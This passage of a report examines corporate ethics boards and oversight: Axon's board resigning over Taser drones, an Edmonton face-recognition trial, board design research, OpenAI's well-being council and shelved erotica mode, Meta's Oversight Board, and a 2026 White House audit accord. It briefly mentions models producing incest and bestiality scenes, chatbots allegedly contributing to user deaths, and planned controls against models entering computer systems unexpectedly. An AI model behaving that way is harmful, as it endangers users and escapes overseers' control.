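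The nine wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only". They left because Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and had embraced the constant surveillance they had warned against for years. They also thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings, and many felt Axon was "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and an earlier shooting in Buffalo, New York. Friedman later pointed out that shooters go into rooms and close the doors, and he said Axon's answer was to cut holes in the doors.

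Smith told the Associated Press that he had gone public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the police at Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He said he had meant to start a conversation and complained that members had left before Axon could hear and address their technical questions. In a statement quoted by Police Magazine, he called the school drone "an idea, not a product".

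This is hard to reconcile with his 2 June tweet that Axon was "officially beginning development". It also misses the point of the operating principles, which applied while Axon was still considering a technology. Friedman asked what the emergency was, since by Axon's own best estimate the drone was a couple of years away.

Smith had a better argument about the board's powers. He reasoned that if the members could govern the company, Axon would have to appoint more people sympathetic to the police, which would undermine the reason for having an advisory board. He may well be right that companies would give binding power only to friendlier boards. But the members had asked Axon only to talk to them first, as it had promised, and had not sought a veto.

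The members who stayed do not appear to have publicly explained why. Smith wrote that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone proposal, which may be part of the reason. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

### The replacement council

Axon (2022) announced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council on 1 September, less than three months after the resignations. Axon calls the council independent, but put one of its own vice-presidents, Regina Holloway, in charge of it.

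The council clearly improves on the old board in one way, because it includes people much closer to those the civil rights groups had asked for in 2018. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists among the members two people who have been in prison, a mother whose son died from gun violence, and several British people who work with young people caught up in crime. But the council reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year. In September 2023, The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website and no copy of its operating principles. Axon later posted a year-end report for 2023.

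The Markup also found that Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its site. Their old web address led to Smith's letter about the pause. The reports remain available because the Policing Project, which staffed the board from outside the company, still hosts copies.

The nine former members published their full account of Project ION on 24 January 2023. Their non-disclosure agreements still applied, but allowed them to comment on anything Axon had made public, including the drones, which Smith had disclosed. The same month, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies at an Axon conference in Las Vegas.

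Some shareholders objected too. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, submitted a proposal that Axon stop developing the drones. The foundation complained that Smith had not sought meaningful input from Axon's own advisers and had still not committed to following the new council's advice. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed. Axon shared no details of the analysis when The Markup asked about it, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

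In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and unmanned ground vehicles. That September a spokesperson said the company was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale. The purchase shows how little the pause committed Axon to, though it doesn't show that Axon had decided to arm drones, which have many other uses for police.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington and one of the nine, told The Markup that commercial pressure can easily override ethics because ethics is open to interpretation and not legally binding. He still thought ethics was important, but said "law needs to be a backstop", because a society decides through law what to forbid and what to require. The old board had reached a similar view in 2019, when it called on governments to regulate face recognition.

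### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

Axon returned to face recognition on 2 December 2025, when it and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of the technology on body cameras. Up to 50 officers took part. The software compared faces with a watch list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk, according to the Associated Press story *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, published in the Daily Herald. A second list held 724 people wanted on serious criminal warrants.

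Officers received no alerts on the street. Trained colleagues checked possible matches later, and the police said they would delete images that matched nobody, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. This made the trial much more cautious than live identification. But police said the technology might later warn officers about dangerous people nearby, which was close to what the civil rights groups had wanted to rule out in 2018.

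Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or scientific testing. He wanted the company to publish its evaluations, and said the decision should not rest with police agencies, "and certainly not" with vendors. He said a pilot was a good idea in principle, but this one lacked transparency. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, went further and argued that communities should ideally ban police use of face recognition.

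Smith (2025) anticipated such worries in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*. He called the trial "early-stage field research", not a launch, and wrote that the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019. He said Axon was proceeding with insights from the new council, but did not say what its members had advised. He presented the 2019 pause as the company's own decision and did not mention the board that had recommended it.

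The 2019 report makes it possible to check the trial against the board's conditions.

| What the board asked for in 2019 | What happened in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy, and equal accuracy across groups | Smith reported better accuracy, but Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can affect results more for darker-skinned people |
| Evidence of benefits | The trial was meant to gather evidence, and police had still to report on it in April 2026 |
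| An open, democratic process before adoption | The police commission, a civilian oversight body, reviewed the plan in September 2025, but police announced it only a day before officers began |
| Limits on how police can use the system | Axon required human review of every match, but let each police force set its own watch list |

Axon partly met some of these conditions, but it did not show that it had met the condition on equal accuracy, which the board had treated as essential. That alone doesn't make the trial wrong, because a small trial is a sensible way to find out whether the software is good enough. Friedman's complaint that the public had little chance to discuss the trial or see the evidence is stronger. A company could also show restraint without an outside board's advice. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, said it could add face recognition to its cameras but had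 chosen not to use it for proactive identification, though it didn't rule out doing so later.

Edmonton also tested Calo's backstop, since Alberta already had a privacy law. The province's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said that the police needed her approval and that the law made no exception for pilot projects. The police answered that they only had to submit a privacy assessment, not wait for a response. They submitted it the day they announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported McLeod's warning that the trial might end before her review did.

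She was right, as McLeod was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). A law can act as a backstop only if someone can enforce it in time, and here the police and the regulator disagreed about whether the police had to wait.

Documents obtained by the Canadian broadcaster CBC added some details that spring. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* named Corsight as the company behind the software, after Axon had declined to identify it. It also reported that a fault had stopped all matching for a week and that police had asked for three more weeks. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the trial had no legal basis. The chair of the police commission disagreed, and expected the police to report on the results before taking any further action.

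Axon does not appear to have announced a face recognition product since. Axon (2026) introduced the Body 5 body camera on 24 October 2026. The press release cites the "independent" advisory council but does not mention face recognition. The camera has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, and Axon says some of that capacity is for AI tools it has yet to develop.

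## Newer boards and stronger powers, 2023 to 2026

Axon's first board lost its influence over the Taser drone when Rick Smith stopped keeping the company's promise to consult it. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) examined what a company could give a board besides promises. They judged each option by how much it might reduce the risk of serious harm to large numbers of people, and were less interested in protecting companies from lawsuits or bad press.

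### Five choices in designing a board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, way of making decisions, and resources. These choices affect one another. Suppose, for example, that a company has built a tool that can copy anyone's voice from a short recording. People who are losing their speech could use it to keep their own voice, but fraudsters could use it to impersonate someone's daughter on the phone. The company wants a board to review the tool before release.

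A company setting up an ethics board first has to decide what the board will do. The board could advise the company's directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethics principles, or hear from whistleblowers. If the board oversees releases, it will examine a product such as a voice tool just before the most important decision, whether to release it. If it reviews risk management, it will check whether the company has a sound way of judging all such products. This review could do more good over time, but it takes skills and hours that part-time members rarely have. The company's own safety staff might also test products less thoroughly because they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

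A board's legal structure affects its independence and its access to information. Employees on an internal committee would know which engineers to ask about the voice tool and could get test results quickly. But senior managers could disband the committee, and its members might damage their careers by opposing a profitable launch. An outside board that is a separate legal entity would be more independent, and its contract with the company could make its decisions binding. It would also take longer to learn what was happening inside the company. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such an arrangement.

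A bad choice of first members can destroy the whole board, as Google found. One solution is for a separate committee to choose them, and for the board to choose its own later members so that the company can't gradually fill it with friends. A company should be able to remove a member for breaking the board's rules, but never for a decision on a case. To judge the voice tool, the board would need people who understand speech software, fraud and the law, and ideally someone who has lost their voice. Including them all would make the board bigger, and bigger boards find it harder to agree. Full-time members would learn how the company really works, but few qualified people would give up their jobs to join.

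Voting rules can decide the outcome. If the board needed 67% of the votes to block the voice tool, an 8–4 vote against it would fail, since eight out of twelve is 66.7%. Axon's board opposed the Taser drone pilot by the same 8–4 margin. A board that can meet only when the company calls a meeting may also be unable to act in an emergency.

Even if a contract makes the board's decisions binding, the company could release the voice tool anyway, and the worst legal consequence would be liability for breaking the contract. The contract might also let the company's directors override the board, perhaps only by a majority as large as the board's. Members without a binding contract can still publish their objections or resign, and employees and shareholders can add to the pressure.

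Finally, the board needs money and information. If the company pays the board directly, it can use the payments as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect route, such as a trust that the company funds several years in advance. Information is harder to protect. The company could withhold a worrying test result or bury it in a very long document. The board could hire specialists to attempt fraud with the voice tool, but this may be an expensive way to learn little if the company has already paid for the same test.

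Schuett and colleagues rely on reasoning and a few real boards, so they can explain what each choice might do but not which combination works best. They think no single design suits every company, and they see a board as a layer of defence added to a company's other safety work. But they expect companies to resist the features most likely to make a board effective, independence and binding decisions. Smith, for example, had defended keeping Axon's board advisory.

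### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI chose a much lighter design for its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, announced on 14 October 2025. Its eight members had expertise in subjects such as psychology, child development and how people use computers. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), they would advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI at all ages, but OpenAI would "remain responsible" for its decisions. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and said it would share what came out of the work, but did not commit to public reports. By June 2026 it listed only six members, apparently without explaining the change.

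OpenAI had already consulted some of the members informally about parental controls for ChatGPT. The company said they helped decide which controls to build first and made its messages to parents of distressed teenagers more caring. Their advice was useful, but it was about how to build a feature, not whether OpenAI should offer it.

That harder question arose hours after OpenAI introduced the council. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The announcement surprised his staff. Altman, like Smith, went public early, but OpenAI had not promised to consult its advisers first.

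The Wall Street Journal later reported that when OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it. They thought erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that children would find ways around any restrictions. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had told the council that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

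OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT. At one point its system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to the Journal's report as relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied, probably correctly, that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be completely foolproof. But about 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so the same error rate across all of them would have let about 12 million into adult mode.

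OpenAI had first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that the company said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding.

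OpenAI's stated reason for stopping closely matches the council members' concern about dependence, but the company had several other reasons, so the decision is not clearly a delayed victory for the council. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that employees doubted the product fitted OpenAI's mission and investors saw too little profit to justify the damage to its reputation. When engineers trained the models on sexual material, the models sometimes produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

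heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, also relaying the Financial Times, treats investors' criticism and internal resistance as decisive. The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI pressed on for weeks after the council objected. But the advisers may have influenced the staff who resisted, and the Journal published the council's warnings shortly before OpenAI shelved the plan. Investors who cared about OpenAI's reputation could hardly have welcomed the headlines. If so, the council's advice had more effect once it became public, and OpenAI had never planned for the public to see it. To separate the council's influence from the rest, a researcher would need to know what OpenAI's managers intended before and after each objection.

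The plan still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content for everyone. The broader dispute about young users also continued. In October, Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) reported that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, had tested ChatGPT for Teens and found failures in five areas. This was a different product, and the findings don't show whether OpenAI had ignored its council's advice on it.

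### Two bodies with more power

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company, which OpenAI's council could not do. The board reviews Meta's decisions about particular Facebook and Instagram posts, such as whether to remove them, and its rulings are binding. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with binding power in practice.

Meta also went to unusual lengths to separate the board from the company's managers. It pays money several years in advance into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts the board's members. Meta appoints the trustees, who formally appoint the members, but a committee of the board proposes new ones. Members serve for three years and can renew twice. In 2023 the board had an annual budget of $20 million and 22 part-time members, who reportedly received six-figure salaries, far more than Axon had paid its board members.

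Because Meta pays the board in advance, it cannot easily punish the board for an unwelcome ruling, but it could decline to provide more money when the current funds run out. The board's binding power is also narrow. It can order Meta to restore a post, but it can only recommend changes to Meta's general rules, and Meta may reject them. It cannot stop Meta from releasing a new AI model. A ruling on a post is easy to check, because anyone can see whether the post is back. It would be much harder to write a contract that made a board's judgement about a model's safety equally clear and enforceable.

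OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is closer to this kind of decision. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, and reportedly has the final say on whether the company releases a model. It is therefore part of OpenAI's own governance, unlike an outside board hired for advice. But a feature such as erotic chat might not count as a model release, so it is unclear whether the committee could have settled the dispute over it.

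The committee gained an outspoken member, the AI safety researcher Christiano, in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Google had also wanted forceful critics on ATEAC, but only as advisers, whereas the OpenAI committee apparently has the power to say no to the company.

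Formal power does not guarantee that a board or the public knows what a company is doing. Schuett and colleagues point out that company directors often work part-time and depend on what managers tell them, which is one reason they might want an ethics board's help. Outsiders know even less. If OpenAI delays a model by a month, they may not know whether the committee objected or the engineers needed more time. Christiano wrote that people should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but they can apply that standard to the committee only if OpenAI discloses enough about the committee's work.

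### Outside audits and the White House accord

Some of this verification could come from an outside audit, in which an independent firm with access to evidence examines a company against set standards. Suppose a standard allowed OpenAI's age check to misclassify no more than 1% of minors as adults. An auditor could test the system, find an error rate of 12%, and report that it had failed. But the auditor would have no basis for deciding whether ChatGPT should offer erotica to adults. The well-being council could advise on that, though it depended on OpenAI for the error rate. A company could sensibly use auditors to check the facts and a board to debate how to act on them.

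Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire auditors in an accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

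The companies set no deadlines in September. They agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". It is also to announce how it will introduce technical controls, including ones to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of their directors review compliance by then.

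Oddly, the companies can hire auditors a month before they need to have their internal standards in place. Since the companies write these standards themselves, an auditor might only confirm that a company follows its own rules. This could still be useful, because companies sometimes break their own rules, but it wouldn't show that the rules were strict enough.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish. The December commitments also don't specify what evidence auditors may see, whether they must publish their findings, or what happens to a company that fails its audit. A company that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer a lenient one, much as it might prefer a friendly ethics board.

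| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Do its decisions bind? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEAC | Google | A draft policy, had it met | No | Nothing; Google had promised a summary |
| Axon's original board | Axon chose the first members, who suggested others | Products in development | No | Reports on its advice |
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Company briefings on plans | No | No commitment to public reports |
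| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees whom Meta appoints | Disputed decisions about posts | Yes, on individual posts | Rulings, but not minutes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Members come from the nonprofit's board | Information on safety and risk | Reportedly yes, on model releases | No set schedule for public reports |
| Auditors under the 2026 accord | Each company hires its own | Not yet defined | No such commitment | Not yet defined |

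In every row, the organisation being examined chooses its examiners or helps choose them. President Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the government picks its members, they will not owe their seats to the companies, though they may owe them to the president.
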